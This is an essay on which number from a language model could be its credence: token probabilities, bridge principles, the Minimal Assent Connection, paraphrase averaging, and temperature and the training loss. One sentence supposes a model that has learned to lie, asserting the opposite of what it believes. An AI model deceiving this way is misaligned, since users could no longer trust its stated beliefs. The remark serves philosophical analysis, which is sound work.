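# Which number in a language model would be its credence?

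## What is a credence, and what numbers does a language model offer?

A credence is a degree of belief in a proposition, usually expressed as a number from 0 to 1. Philosophers use credences to describe how sure someone is of something, and how sure she ought to be. Researchers who test large language models, the neural networks behind chatbots such as ChatGPT, now talk about models in the same way, saying, for example, that a model is "80% confident" in its answer. But a language model produces several numbers that this percentage could refer to, and they can differ widely for the same model and question. Which of them, if any, would be the model's credence?

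### Degrees of belief

A proposition is what someone believes or asserts, as distinct from the words used to express it. "Canberra is the capital of Australia" and "Australia's capital is Canberra" are two sentences that express one proposition. In *Beliefs and Degrees of Belief*, the philosopher Titelbaum uses the example of a physicist friend to explain why belief in propositions needs degrees. She believes that nuclear fusion is a viable energy source and that her car will stop when she presses the brake. She stakes her life on the belief about her car every time she drives to work, but she would not stake it on the one about fusion. Saying only that she believes both propositions leaves out this difference in confidence.

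Most theorists who work with credences hold that they should behave like probabilities. In the version in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Bayesian Epistemology*, credences in a set of possibilities, exactly one of which must hold, are never negative and sum to 1. The credence in a proposition is the sum of the credences in the possibilities where it is true, a rule called additivity. One argument for additivity uses betting. Suppose someone has credence 0.75 in A and 0.30 in not-A, and will pay a price in line with each credence. She pays $75 for a ticket worth $100 if A is true, and $30 for a ticket worth $100 if A is false. Exactly one ticket pays out, so she has spent $105 to get $100. Additivity is a first test for any number proposed as a model's credence.

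Being 75% confident that it will rain is different from believing that the chance of rain is 75%. The first number measures how confident a person is that it will rain, while the second is part of what she believes. *Belief about Probability* (Buchanan and Dogramaci 2024) gives an example in which the two numbers differ. Someone tosses a fair coin to decide whether the next toss will use a double-headed or a double-tailed coin, and you don't see how it lands. You know that the objective chance of heads on the next toss is either 0 or 1, so you are certain that it isn't 50%, yet you are 50% confident of heads.

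Buchanan and Dogramaci think instead that credences are beliefs about evidential probability, meaning how well the evidence supports the proposition. In the coin case that probability is one half. Schwarz, in *Are credences beliefs about probability?*, replies that we can make sense of an agent who accepts bets on a proposition and says she is sure of it, while judging that her evidence supports it poorly. She may be irrational, but we shouldn't be able to make sense of her if her credence were simply her judgement about the evidence. Schwarz allows that a reworked version of the view escapes this objection, though he suspects that we can understand the beliefs it then appeals to only by way of credence. There is a similar distinction in language models. A model can write "75%" in its text, or it can give the word "Yes" a probability of 0.75 without the number appearing in any text.

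Some people find numerical credences suspect even in humans, because nobody has numbers in their head. Titelbaum compares this to refusing to measure a gas's temperature because its molecules don't have numbers attached to them. Numbers can represent people's attitudes well if those attitudes have enough structure. Schwarz points out that the scale is a convention, and that 0 to 100 would work as well as 0 to 1. The choice of scale is harmless because every 0.8 becomes an 80. But two quantities that rank the same propositions differently are not just different scales, so the choice between them would matter.

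### From text to probabilities

A language model works on tokens, units of text that may be a word, part of a word or a punctuation mark. Keeling and Street (2024), in *On the attribution of confidence to large language models*, describe the path from there. The network turns each token of the prompt into a list of numbers and passes these lists through many layers of computation, which mix in information from the surrounding text. At the end it gives every token in its vocabulary a raw score, the logit, which is higher the more likely that token is to come next. A function called the softmax turns the logits into probabilities that sum to 1. If token k has logit xₖ, its probability is

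pₖ = exp(xₖ / T) ÷ Σᵢ exp(xᵢ / T),

where the sum runs over the whole vocabulary. T is the temperature, a setting that the user can change. Below 1 it sharpens the distribution and above 1 it flattens it; Keeling and Street suggest the value used in training, typically 1, as the non-arbitrary one.

Suppose a vocabulary has only three tokens, the prompt is "The cat sat on the", and the logits are 2 for "mat", 1 for "chair" and 0 for "train". At T = 1 the exponentials are 7.39, 2.72 and 1, which add to 11.11. Dividing each by the total gives probabilities of about 0.67, 0.24 and 0.09.

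Software produces text by sampling, which means it draws one token at random according to these probabilities, appends it to the prompt, and runs the model again on the longer text. Given the prompt "Who directed Fight Club?", the first draw might give "David" and the second "Fincher". The probability of a whole completion is the product of the probabilities of its tokens, each given everything before it (*Rare Event Analysis of Large Language Models*, 2026). If "David" had probability 0.9 and "Fincher" after it had probability 0.95, the probability of "David Fincher" would be 0.9 × 0.95 = 0.855.

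In some older systems, "the model's confidence" had a fairly obvious meaning. An image classifier, for example, puts a single probability distribution over a fixed list of labels, and its confidence is the probability of the label it picks. A language model has no fixed list of possible answers and produces a new distribution at every token, as *Uncertainty Quantification for Hallucination Detection in Large Language Models* (Kang, Bakman and colleagues, 2025) notes. None of those distributions is over answers, let alone propositions.

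Two stages of training shape the probabilities. In pretraining, developers show the model large amounts of text and adjust its parameters to give a higher probability to the token that came next. The loss, called cross-entropy, is the negative logarithm of that probability, and a model that minimized it perfectly would match the distribution of its training text. Post-training, which makes the model useful, usually starts with more next-token training on examples of instructions with good responses. Reinforcement learning then rewards the model's own outputs for pleasing human raters or solving tasks. Wagner and Abend (2025), in *Express Your Doubts*, stress that this reward applies to single outputs and never to a distribution, so the model would score highest by putting all the probability on the best response. In practice, developers add a penalty for moving too far from the pretrained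 model. The softmax is the same after post-training, but its outputs have been trained towards different targets.

### Calibration

The usual way to check a confidence measure is to compare it with how often the answers are right. A measure is calibrated if, of the answers to which it gives 80%, about 80% are correct. Researchers often summarize the mismatch as the expected calibration error. They sort answers into bins by confidence, take the gap between average confidence and accuracy in each bin, and average the gaps, weighting each bin by its share of the answers:

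ECE = Σ (answers in bin ÷ all answers) × |accuracy − average confidence|.

Suppose a model answers 100 questions. A measure gives 50 of the answers a confidence of 0.9, and 40 of those are right; it gives the other 50 a confidence of 0.6, and 30 are right. The first bin has a gap of 0.1 and the second has none, so the calibration error is 0.5 × 0.1 + 0.5 × 0 = 0.05. A cruder measure gives all 100 answers a confidence of 0.7. Since 70 are right, its error is zero, although it doesn't distinguish right answers from wrong ones. Low calibration error is therefore desirable but not enough to identify a credence. Keeling and Street also cite Stephanie Lin and colleagues, who point out that a model could be calibrated merely by imitating a calibrated person.

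### Why something has to select the number

Interpretationism is the view that someone has certain beliefs and desires if the best interpretation of their behaviour and situation says they do. Herrmann and Levinstein (2024), in *Standards for Belief Representations in LLMs*, trace one form of the approach to the philosopher Donald Davidson. An interpreter starts from what a subject does and says and applies general maxims, such as that a good interpretation makes the subject mostly right and mostly consistent. Suppose someone packs an umbrella, cancels her picnic and bets on rain. If the best overall interpretation of her behaviour is that she believes it will rain, then she believes it, and interpretationists hold that no further hidden fact could make that interpretation wrong. Millière and Buckner (2026), in *The Philosophy of Language Models*, describe a related view about models: if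 attitudes best explain a model's coherent and seemingly rational use of language, we may ascribe them without first examining its mechanism.

We can identify a person's credences largely from her choices. Decision theorists have proved that if someone's preferences among gambles satisfy certain axioms, exactly one credence function represents her as maximizing expected utility. Herrmann and Levinstein doubt that this helps with language models, because it is unclear whether models have preferences, and nobody can reward a model for an accurate forecast with something it clearly cares about. They were writing when most models only produced text in a conversation. Models that act as agents, the subject of *Uncertainty Quantification for LLM Agents* (2026), provide more behaviour to interpret, but that behaviour may not determine a single number.

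Herrmann and Levinstein would rather look for credences in a language model's internal activity than in its outputs. A probe is a small separate model that learns to predict from this activity whether the sentence being processed is true. If a probe found an internal quantity that tracked truth by degrees, and that the language model used to produce its output, there would be a strong case for calling that quantity the model's credence, whatever its outputs were. So far the evidence does not show that such a quantity exists. Millière and Buckner report an earlier experiment by Herrmann and Levinstein in which probes trained on a set of statements did worse than chance on the negations of those statements. Keeling and Street add that even a belief-like representation of truth need not come in degrees.

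Nobody has found a quantity inside a language model that is clearly its credence, and the model's outputs supply several candidates. Interpretationists hold that the best interpretation of a model settles what it believes, so they can't appeal to a real credence that the model has independently of interpretation. They need a reason why an interpretation that uses one number is better than an interpretation that uses another, or they must accept that some interpretations tie.

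Philosophers also disagree about whether language models have credences at all. Keeling and Street think it is plausible that they do, but find the evidence inconclusive. The question here is which number would be a model's credence if it has any.

### The candidates

Suppose someone asks a made-up model, "What is the capital of Australia?" The correct answer is Canberra, and Sydney is the tempting mistake. The proposition is that Canberra is the capital of Australia, which the model could express by writing "Canberra", "It's Canberra" or a full sentence. An observer could take any of the following as the model's credence in this proposition.

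| Candidate | What one computes | Access needed | Choices left open |
|---|---|---|---|
| Token probability | The softmax probability of one token, such as "Canberra", or "Yes" if the prompt asks whether Canberra is the capital | Token probabilities | Which token or tokens count; how to word the prompt |
| Rescaled token probability | The same probability at a temperature other than 1 | Logits, or the probabilities of all tokens | The temperature |
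| Sequence probability | The product of the probabilities of all the tokens in an answer | Token probabilities | Which wording of the answer; whether to add up several wordings |
| Length-normalized score | The geometric mean of those token probabilities | Token probabilities | Which wording; whether the token is the right unit of length |
| Sampling frequency | The share of independent runs on one prompt that give the answer | Text only | Number of runs; temperature and sampling method; which answers count as the same |
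| Marginal answer probability | The probability of the answer, averaged over the chains of thought (reasoning texts) that the model might write first, weighted by how likely each is | Text only for an estimate by counting; token probabilities for a finer one | How to prompt for reasoning; how many chains to sample |
| Stated confidence | The probability that the model reports in its own text | Text only | How to word the request; one report or the average of several |

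The access column matters in practice. *UQLM* (2025) describes a software package for measuring uncertainty that includes sequence probability and a length-normalized score, both of which work only if the model's provider exposes token probabilities. Many companies don't, as *Mapping the Course for Prompt-based Structured Prediction* (2025) notes, so researchers fall back on repeated sampling or on asking the model how confident it is. But the fact that outsiders can get a number is no reason to think it is the model's credence.

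Most of the rows give the same number when the model always answers with a single token and stops, writes no reasoning first, and runs at temperature 1 with no tokens excluded from sampling. The answer then has only one token probability, so the product and the geometric mean both equal it. The share of "Canberra" answers over many runs converges on the same value, and there are no chains of thought to average over. Only stated confidence could still differ, because it comes from a separate piece of text. The other candidates differ from one another when an answer has several tokens or several possible wordings, when someone changes the temperature, or when the model reasons before it answers. Ordinary use of a language model usually involves at least one of these.

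## How can the probability of a word give a credence in a proposition?

The simplest candidate is the probability of a single token. Suppose someone asks the made-up model "Is Canberra the capital of Australia?" and it gives "Yes" a probability of 0.50. This is the probability that the next token is "Yes", which can differ from the model's confidence that Canberra is the capital. *The Probabilistic Structure of Large Language Models* (2026) points out that a model could predict tokens with perfect calibration and still give a high probability to a false statement, because the false statement is a plausible way for the text to go on.

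The probability a model gives to "Yes" as the next token is already a probability of the proposition that "Yes" comes next. But Keeling and Street note that researchers attribute credences to models about much more than which token follows which. For other propositions, we need what they call a bridge principle, a rule for getting from the model's output probabilities to its credences. They consider three such principles, each meant to fix the one before, and argue that all of them fail.

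### Three bridge principles

Suppose the model gives these probabilities to the first token of its reply:

| First token | Probability |
|---|---|
| "Yes" | 0.50 |
| Other affirmatives, such as "yes", "Sure" and "Absolutely" | 0.10 |
| "No" | 0.20 |
| "Probably" | 0.12 |
| Everything else | 0.08 |

According to the simple bridge principle, the model's credence in a proposition X is the probability of "Yes" after a prompt s that asks it to affirm or deny X:

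cr(X) = p("Yes" | s) = 0.50.

Keeling and Street reject this because "Yes" is only one of several tokens that affirm X. Lowercase "yes", for example, is a different token. If further training moved 0.10 of the probability from "Yes" to "Sure", the model's credence would fall to 0.40 under the simple principle, though the model would be as likely as before to affirm that Canberra is the capital.

The additive bridge principle removes this dependence on one word by summing over every affirmative token:

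cr(X) = Σ p(t | s), over all affirmative tokens t, = 0.50 + 0.10 = 0.60.

The difficulty now is that some tokens neither affirm nor deny anything, yet always get at least a little probability. Keeling and Street's examples are "triangle" and "Basingstoke". If we sum the denials in the same way, the model's credence that Canberra is not the capital is 0.20, and the two credences add up to 0.80 instead of 1. This violates additivity, and bets priced by these credences would again guarantee a loss. The problem is worse for a model that often declines to answer. Suppose it declines with probability 0.90, outputs "Yes" with probability 0.09 and outputs "No" with probability 0.01. The additive principle gives it a credence of only 0.09 in the proposition, even though it is nine times as likely to output "Yes" as "No".

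The normalised bridge principle leaves the irrelevant tokens out of the total:

cr(X) = affirmatives ÷ (affirmatives + denials) = 0.60 ÷ (0.60 + 0.20) = 0.75.

The same reply then gives a credence of 0.25 that Canberra is not the capital, and the evasive model's credence is a more sensible 0.90. The justification for the principle is that "Yes" and "No" express attitudes towards the proposition, whereas "triangle" doesn't. Keeling and Street object that "Probably", "unlikely", "perhaps" and "unsure" also express such attitudes. If we count "Yes" because of what it means, we have no good reason to ignore "Probably".

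### What to do with "Probably"

The three principles give 0.50, 0.60 and 0.75 for the same distribution, and none of them accounts for the 0.12 on "Probably". The table shows some ways one could try to include it, all of which ignore the 0.08 on other tokens.

| Treatment of "Probably" | Calculation | Credence that Canberra is the capital |
|---|---|---|
| Leave it out | 0.60 ÷ 0.80 | 0.75 |
| Count it as an affirmation | 0.72 ÷ 0.92 | 0.78 |
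| Score it as an answer of 0.7 | (0.60 × 1 + 0.12 × 0.7 + 0.20 × 0) ÷ 0.92 | 0.74 |
| Keep it as a separate, undecided answer | 0.60 ÷ 0.92 | 0.65 |

Scoring the hedge looks the most promising, because there is evidence about what numbers such words stand for. *Teaching Language Models to Faithfully Express their Uncertainty* (2025) takes its numbers from a meta-analysis of how people use 35 expressions, from "impossible" to "definite". Models seem to interpret these words in much the same way. *How Unlikely Is "Unlikely"?* (2026) had 19 models assign numbers to eleven such words, and the average answers were close to those of human participants across most of the scale. The models' numbers for opposites such as "likely" and "unlikely" also came closer than people's to adding up to 100.

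Even with a number for "Probably", Keeling and Street would still object that we have two scales, the probability of a reply and the strength of the attitude it expresses, with no obvious way to combine them. The calculation in the table multiplies them, which treats "Yes" as an expression of complete certainty. But all three principles assumed that the *probability* of "Yes" shows how confident the model is, so a model can say "Yes" without being certain. Multiplying also gives the same score, 0.7, to a model that always answers "Probably" and to one that answers "Yes" 70% of the time and "No" 30% of the time, although only the first gives a steady answer of moderate confidence.

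Keeping "Probably" separate avoids inventing a number for it. *Toward a Graded Measure of Belief Stability in Large Language Models* (2026) describes a similar scheme, in which a probe sorts propositions into true, false and neither, and the researchers interpret "neither" as suspended belief. In the Canberra case, such a scheme gives 0.65 for belief, 0.22 for disbelief and 0.13 for neither. This may describe the model better, but it is not a credence function, because the credences in a proposition and its negation must add up to 1, leaving nothing for a third attitude.

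### The Minimal Assent Connection

Hofweber, Stengel-Eskin and colleagues (2024), in *Are Language Models Rational?*, defend a definition with the same form as the normalised principle. They call it the Minimal Assent Connection. The prompt is always "Is it the case that p?", where p is the proposition. An assent sequence is any reply that affirms p, including replies of several tokens such as "I couldn't agree more", and a dissent sequence is any reply that denies it. Then

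as(p) = Σ P(s | "Is it the case that p?"), over all assent sequences s,

ds(p) = Σ P(s | "Is it the case that p?"), over all dissent sequences s,

cr(p) = as(p) ÷ (as(p) + ds(p)).

Hofweber and colleagues divide by the sum of assent and dissent because a model may reply that, as an AI, it can't address such matters, and the probability of that reply has nothing to do with how strongly the model believes p. An added instruction, or blocking all other tokens, could instead force the model to choose between "yes" and "no". They prefer not to do this because it alters the model or its input, and they want a definition that applies to any unmodified language model.

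Nobody can list every assent sequence, so they suggest the Yes-No approximation, which uses only "yes" and "no". In the Canberra example, if we take "Yes" alone, this gives 0.50 ÷ 0.70 = 0.71 instead of 0.75. Li, He and Li (2026), in *Beyond Calibration*, used nearly the same formula on Qwen3.8-27B, an open-weight model, and logged the total probability of the two words before normalization. The median was 0.968 when they ignored capitalization and spaces, so other affirmatives and hedges could hardly have changed the typical result. The approximation is less safe for other kinds of question. When they asked whether one of two labels applied, "yes" and "no" together got less than 0.8 in about 30% of cases.

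Hofweber and colleagues deliberately exclude hedged replies. They hold that "I am certain that p" is an appropriate reply only if one's credence in p is very high, so a mismatch between a model's hedges and its credences would be a kind of incoherence. To look for such mismatches, we need to determine the credence without using the hedges, because otherwise the two would not be independent. They suggest reading "I am quite sure that p" as "p, and I am quite sure of it", where the first part is assent and the second is the model's comment on its own state.

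This is a better reason for excluding hedges than the one Keeling and Street attack, because it doesn't depend on the claim that hedges are irrelevant. But it only partly answers them. Wanting to compare hedges with credences is a reason to want a measure that leaves hedges out, but it doesn't show that the remaining replies contain enough information to fix the credence. And while "I am quite sure that p" can be split into an assertion and a comment, "Probably" contains no plain assertion of p. Suppose a model answers "Probably" with probability 0.98 and "No" with probability 0.02. Its assent probability is 0 and its dissent probability is 0.02, so the measure gives it a credence of 0 in p. If the remaining 0.02 were on "Yes", the measure would give it a credence of 1. The model's behaviour is almost the same in both cases, and in both it suggests a credence above one half.

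Extreme cases like this may be rare, and when "Probably" has a probability of 0.12, most of the treatments in the table above give values within a few hundredths of each other. But Keeling and Street also asked why the probability of affirming a proposition should indicate strength of belief at all. Hofweber and colleagues mostly rely on it being natural that a more confident model is more likely to answer "yes", other things being equal. They also describe a strong belief as one that is harder to give up in light of new evidence. That would be an independent sign of strength, but the definition doesn't measure it. *Toward a Graded Measure of Belief Stability in Large Language Models* reports a related comparison, using a probe's probabilities instead of the probability of "yes". A proposition's probability predicted a good part of how well the belief held up when conditioned on other propositions,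 but some of the variation in stability was independent of it.

Hofweber and colleagues also limit the definition to what they call revealed belief, the belief that shows in a model's answers to questions. The definition would fail for a model that had learned to lie, in the sense of asserting the opposite of what it believes, because a confident lie would count as a confident belief. They doubt that we can yet make sense of such lying in language models, since we would need an account of what a model believes that didn't depend on the text it produces.

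### Counting each reply once

Including longer replies can count the same probability twice. Suppose the list of assent sequences contains both "Yes" and "Yes, it is". The probability of "Yes" as the next token is the probability that the reply *begins* with "Yes", so it already includes the probability of every longer reply that begins that way. *From Language Models over Tokens to Language Models over Characters* (2024) calls this a prefix probability and defines it as the sum of the probabilities of all strings that start with the given one. If "Yes" has probability 0.50 and the model continues with ", it is" 30% of the time, then "Yes, it is" has probability 0.15. Adding the two gives 0.65, which counts the 0.15 twice. With a "Yes" probability of 0.90 and more continuations on the list, the total could exceed 1.

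Hofweber and colleagues don't specify whether P(s) is the probability that a reply begins with s or that s is the whole reply. One solution is to count only complete replies. Language models have a special token that ends the text, and the probability of a complete reply is the product of the probabilities of its tokens and this end token, as *On the Proper Treatment of Units in Surprisal Theory* (2026) sets out. Suppose a reply begins with "Yes" with probability 0.50. If the model stops there 70% of the time, the complete reply "Yes" has probability 0.35. If it always stops after "Yes, it is", that complete reply has probability 0.15, and the two correctly sum to 0.50.

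The alternative is to make the list prefix-free, which means removing any sequence that starts with another sequence on it. *Stochastic Estimation of Transduced Language Models* (2026) defines this operation. For example, "Yes, it is" is removed because the probability of "Yes" already includes it. This is much easier to compute, but it counts every reply that starts with "Yes" as assent, including "Yes and no" and "Yes, if you ignore what I said about Sydney". Complete replies can instead be sorted by their full meaning, but there are infinitely many of them, as Keeling and Street remark, so in practice one has to use a finite list or estimate the total by sampling.

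Dixon (2026), in *Calibrating Semantic Uncertainty from Observable Language-Model Probabilities*, applies the idea to complete replies. In one example, a model that reads a patient's record gives 0.45 to "urgent review", 0.15 to "immediate escalation" and 0.40 to "routine follow-up". The first two both count as urgent, so the probability of an urgent case is 0.60. Dixon puts replies that fit none of the listed meanings in a separate category and divides by the total probability of the listed meanings, as the normalised principle does. He also reports that total, the coverage. In the Canberra example, he would report 0.75 with a coverage of 0.80, so that a reader could distinguish this model from one that rarely answers.

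Dixon proves that the result is unique once the grouping is fixed, but two defensible groupings can give different results. For example, "I think so" could be counted as affirming that Canberra is the capital or as a hedge. Hofweber and colleagues accept that their lists also involve debatable choices. Dixon then fits a further function that converts the grouped probabilities into the correct probabilities for the evidence, using cases in which he knows the correct probabilities independently. He says that the output is not the model's "true belief". If all goes well, the output is a good estimate of what someone should believe given the patient's record, whereas a credence is what the subject does believe, which may fit the evidence poorly.

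### A proposition and its negation

The normalised formula makes assent and dissent add up to 1 for a single question, but it doesn't guarantee that the model's credences in p and not-p do. Under the Minimal Assent Connection, the credence in not-p comes from a separate prompt, "Is it the case that Canberra is not the capital of Australia?", rather than from the probability of dissenting from p. Suppose the model assents to this prompt with probability 0.30 and dissents with probability 0.50. Its credence in not-p is then 0.30 ÷ 0.80 = 0.375, which adds up to 1.125 with its credence of 0.75 in p.

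The softmax doesn't prevent this, because it doesn't constrain how the probabilities after one prompt relate to those after another. *Do "True" and "False" Add Up to One?* (2026) similarly points out that, in simulations where models report probabilities, separate calls to a model are separate contexts, so the probability axioms alone don't force the reports from two calls to agree.

Hofweber and colleagues blame this mismatch on the model, not the definition. They say that assenting to not-p exactly as strongly as one dissents from p is at most a requirement of rationality, and shouldn't be part of what it means to have a credence. People have incoherent credences, and a definition that ruled this out would leave no room for irrational believers. In the example, as(not-p) is 0.30 and ds(p) is 0.20, and they would count this difference against the model's rationality.

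To show that coherence is a real requirement, Hofweber and colleagues use an argument from accuracy by the philosopher James Joyce. The Brier score measures inaccuracy by adding up the squared distances between credences and truth values, with 1 for true and 0 for false. For a credence of 0.75 that Canberra is the capital and 0.375 that it isn't, the score is 0.25² + 0.375² ≈ 0.203 if Canberra is the capital, and 0.75² + 0.625² ≈ 0.953 if it isn't. Credences of 0.6875 and 0.3125, which add up to 1, score about 0.195 and 0.945 instead. These coherent credences are more accurate in both cases, and Joyce proved that for any incoherent credences there are coherent ones that are more accurate whatever the facts are. Anyone who aims at the truth therefore has a reason to be coherent. Hofweber and colleagues think this applies to models trained towards truthfulness, but not to models with only ordinary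 pretraining.

A definition of credence can reasonably allow for incoherence, provided that the incoherence is in the model and not in the way of measuring it. On this point, the experiment by Li and colleagues is awkward for the Minimal Assent Connection. They took 160 short texts, each with three possible labels of which exactly one applies, and asked Qwen3.8-27B both "Is it true that the label is X?" and "Is it true that the label is not X?" for every label, which made 480 pairs of questions. They measured the normalised probability of "yes" as the first token, and the sum for each pair differed from 1 by 0.293 on average. In 196 pairs the model favoured "no" for both questions. For the label "entailment", which means that one sentence follows from another, the average probability of "yes" was 0.11 when the question was whether the label applied, and only 0.42 when it was whether the label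 did not apply.

When Li and colleagues asked the same model to write down its probabilities, the average miss was 0.122, usually in the other direction, with the model favouring "yes" for both questions in 47 pairs and "no" for both in 10. They conclude that the incoherence comes partly from how one reads out the probability and not from the model's underlying judgement. The study covers only one ordinary language model, which the researchers prevented from reasoning before it answered, and one wording of the negation. The written probabilities were also coarse, since 70% of them were either 0.95 or 0.05. Li and colleagues also cite a comparison with human judges in which GPT-5 satisfied the rule for p and not-p almost perfectly, so misses this large are not a general feature of language models. Still, a good interpretation is supposed to make its subject mostly consistent where it can.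 If one way of reading a model makes it deny both a statement and its negation in four cases out of ten, and another makes the same model much more coherent, an interpretationist should therefore hesitate to attribute the difference to irrationality.

One could restore coherence by combining the two questions. Averaging the credence in p with 1 minus the credence in not-p gives (0.75 + 0.625) ÷ 2 = 0.6875, the number that did better on the Brier score. But a measure that corrects every mismatch cannot show whether the model's original credences were coherent, and Hofweber and colleagues wanted to avoid such a measure. Correcting one pair at a time also does not guarantee additivity in general. When Li and colleagues asked about the three labels separately, Qwen's first-token probabilities summed to 0.71 on average, although exactly one label had to apply.

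### Two wordings of one question

Keeling and Street raise another objection, which would remain even if we knew what to do with every possible reply. A model can give different probabilities after "Did Fincher direct Fight Club?" and "Is it true that Fincher directed Fight Club?", although both questions are about the same proposition. Credences belong to propositions, but these probabilities also depend on how the question is worded. A principle that uses only one of the prompts favours it arbitrarily.

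Hofweber and colleagues' fixed prompt, "Is it the case that p?", leaves us to choose the sentence that replaces p. "Canberra is the capital of Australia" and "Australia's capital is Canberra" express the same proposition, but they give two different prompts and possibly two different credences.

Some of the variation disappears once we group replies by meaning. In another of Dixon's examples, one wording of a question gives 0.45 to "urgent review" and 0.15 to "immediate escalation", and a second gives them 0.20 and 0.40. The most probable phrase changes, but the total for an urgent case is 0.60 both times. When the totals differ as well, the obvious remedy is to average over wordings. Scherrer, Shi and colleagues (2023), in *Evaluating the Moral Beliefs Encoded in LLMs*, did this in a survey that asked 28 models to choose between two actions in moral dilemmas. They presented each dilemma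 in six forms, from three templates and two orders of the actions. Applied to credences, their formula is

cr(p) = Σ w(z) × cr(p | z),

where cr(p | z) is the credence from wording z and the weights w(z) sum to 1.

Suppose one wording of the Canberra question gives 0.75 and another gives 0.55. With equal weights the credence is 0.65, while weights of 0.9 and 0.1 make it 0.73. Scherrer and colleagues say that the weights have no natural distribution, so the analyst has to choose one, and that different choices can lead to different conclusions. They use equal weights, as does the more recent *On the Context Sensitivity of LLM Moral Judgment* (2026). But even with equal weights, the average depends on which wordings are included. Adding a third question that differs from the second by a comma and also gives 0.55 lowers the average to 0.62.

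Scherrer and colleagues mention that a natural distribution would require a model of how a typical user asks. Weights based on this would suit someone who wants to predict the answers users get. But it would be odd to define the language model's credence with them, because the credence would then change whenever users changed their habits, even if the language model stayed the same. We could instead weight each wording by the probability that the language model gives it as a piece of text. Those weights would favour short and common phrasings, and it's hard to see why a common phrasing should be better evidence of what the model believes. Keeling and Street allow that some technique involving repeated answers might deal with paraphrase, but they want an independent reason to think that it would track the model's credence.

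An average also hides how much the answers vary. A model that gives 0.5 for every wording and a model that gives 1 for half of them and 0 for the other half both average 0.5. Scherrer and colleagues therefore report a separate measure of consistency across question forms. They find it hard to interpret models that are confident on each form but inconsistent between forms, which seem to have definite beliefs that depend on the phrasing. Calling such a model 50% confident would be misleading. If a person firmly answered yes to "Is Canberra the capital of Australia?" and no to "Is Australia's capital Canberra?", we would suspect that she had misunderstood one of the questions rather than describe her as undecided.

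## Is there a reason to read the probabilities at temperature one?

Suppose someone asks a language model whether Canberra is the capital of Australia, "Yes" and "No" are the only possible replies, and "Yes" has a probability of 0.75 at temperature 1. At a different temperature, the same network gives "Yes" a different probability after the same prompt. Anyone who takes one of these probabilities as the model's credence needs a reason to prefer that temperature to the others.

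### What the temperature does to the odds

The softmax divides every logit by T, so the ratio between the probabilities of two tokens j and k is

pⱼ ÷ pₖ = exp((xⱼ − xₖ) / T).

If the odds between two options are r at T = 1, they are r^(1/T) at temperature T. For example, a probability of 0.75 at T = 1 means odds of 3 to 1, which become 3² = 9 to 1 at T = 0.5 and √3 ≈ 1.73 to 1 at T = 2.

| Temperature | Odds of "Yes" | Probability of "Yes" |
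|---|---|---|
| 0.25 | 81 | 0.99 |
| 0.5 | 9 | 0.90 |
| 1 | 3 | 0.75 |
| 2 | 1.73 | 0.63 |
| 4 | 1.32 | 0.57 |

When there are more than two tokens, one gets the probabilities at temperature T by raising each probability at temperature one to the power 1/T and dividing by the sum of the results. *The Well-Tempered Classifier* (Mattei and Loureiro, 2026) points out that this gives the same answer as working from the logits, so the probabilities are enough.

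Changing the temperature never changes which token is most probable after a given prompt, but it can change which of two answers to different questions the model seems more confident in. Suppose one question has two answers with a probability of 0.5 each, and another has a top answer with 0.45 and eleven others with 0.05 each. At T = 1 the model seems slightly more confident in its answer to the first question. At T = 0.5 that answer stays at 0.5, but the top answer to the second question rises to 0.45² ÷ (0.45² + 11 × 0.05²) = 0.88. Changing the temperature is therefore different from converting probabilities to percentages, which would keep the two answers in the same order.

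Keeling and Street say that temperature poses a problem for inferring credences from repeated sampling, as do sampling methods such as top-p and top-k that leave out improbable tokens. The temperature problem affects any number that comes out of the softmax. They argue that a model's credences, if it has any, are presumably encoded in its parameters, whereas the user chooses the temperature, usually to make the text more or less predictable. A user who sets T close to 0 will get "Yes" practically every time, but the network still computes the same logits, so it would be strange to say that she had made the model certain.

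Keeling and Street argue that the training temperature is not arbitrary, because training corrects the predictions the model makes at this temperature, so the probabilities there reflect what it has learned. They add that using this temperature only removes a source of distortion. We would still need a positive reason to think the undistorted numbers indicate credences.

### The argument from the training loss

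The mathematics of pretraining makes the reply stronger. Suppose that in text of a certain kind the next token is "Yes" with frequency q and "No" otherwise. If the model gives "Yes" a probability of p, its average cross-entropy loss is

L(p) = −q ln p − (1 − q) ln(1 − p).

The slope of this function is −q/p + (1 − q)/(1 − p), which is negative when p is below q, zero when they are equal and positive when p is above q. The average loss is therefore lowest when p = q. Suppose q is 0.75 and the model gives "Yes" a probability of 0.75 at temperature one, so that the average loss is 0.562. A temperature of 0.5 would raise the probability of "Yes" to 0.90 and the loss to 0.655. A temperature of 2 would lower the probability to 0.63 and raise the loss to 0.593.

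The same holds for any number of tokens. The average loss exceeds its minimum by Σ qₖ ln(qₖ ÷ pₖ), the Kullback-Leibler divergence, which is zero if the two distributions are the same and positive otherwise. Statisticians call a scoring rule with this property strictly proper. The Brier score is another example. Some plausible rules are not proper. If the loss were 1 − p, the average loss for q = 0.75 would be 0.75 − 0.5p, which is lowest at p = 1. Training with that loss would drive the model to complete certainty about anything more likely than not.

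Developers compute the loss at T = 1, so training pushes the probabilities at T = 1 towards the true frequencies. This is a reason to read the probabilities at whichever temperature developers used to compute the loss, which need not be 1. If they had divided all logits by 2 during training, the network could have learned logits twice as large, and the probabilities at T = 2 would have matched the frequencies.

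Training should also make temperature one fit the text best. If some other temperature fitted better, training could have captured the improvement by multiplying all the logits by a constant, which only requires larger or smaller weights in the network's last layer. Nakkiran, Bradley and colleagues (2025) generalise this idea in *Trained on Tokens, Calibrated on Concepts*. If a model is right only 60% of the time when it is 70% confident in an answer, lowering the probability of its favoured answer in all those cases would reduce its loss. They prove that a model's confidence in its top answers is perfectly calibrated if and only if no adjustment of this kind would reduce its loss. They assume that real models have no such improvements left to make, and expect this to hold only where the adjustment is easy to learn, which requires the model to be able to predict which answer it is likely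 to give before it starts writing.

The argument has an obvious gap, because the loss measures how well a model predicts tokens and not whether the text is true. If a fifth of the relevant texts named Sydney as Australia's capital, a model with the lowest possible loss would give Sydney a probability of 0.2, however strong the evidence for Canberra elsewhere in its training data. Wagner and Abend say that a model which recovers the distribution of its text recovers the probabilities of events only if the text reports those events without bias. Nakkiran and colleagues' theorem has the same limit, because it concerns questions and reference answers that resemble the training data. They expect it not to hold on TruthfulQA, a set of questions about common human misconceptions.

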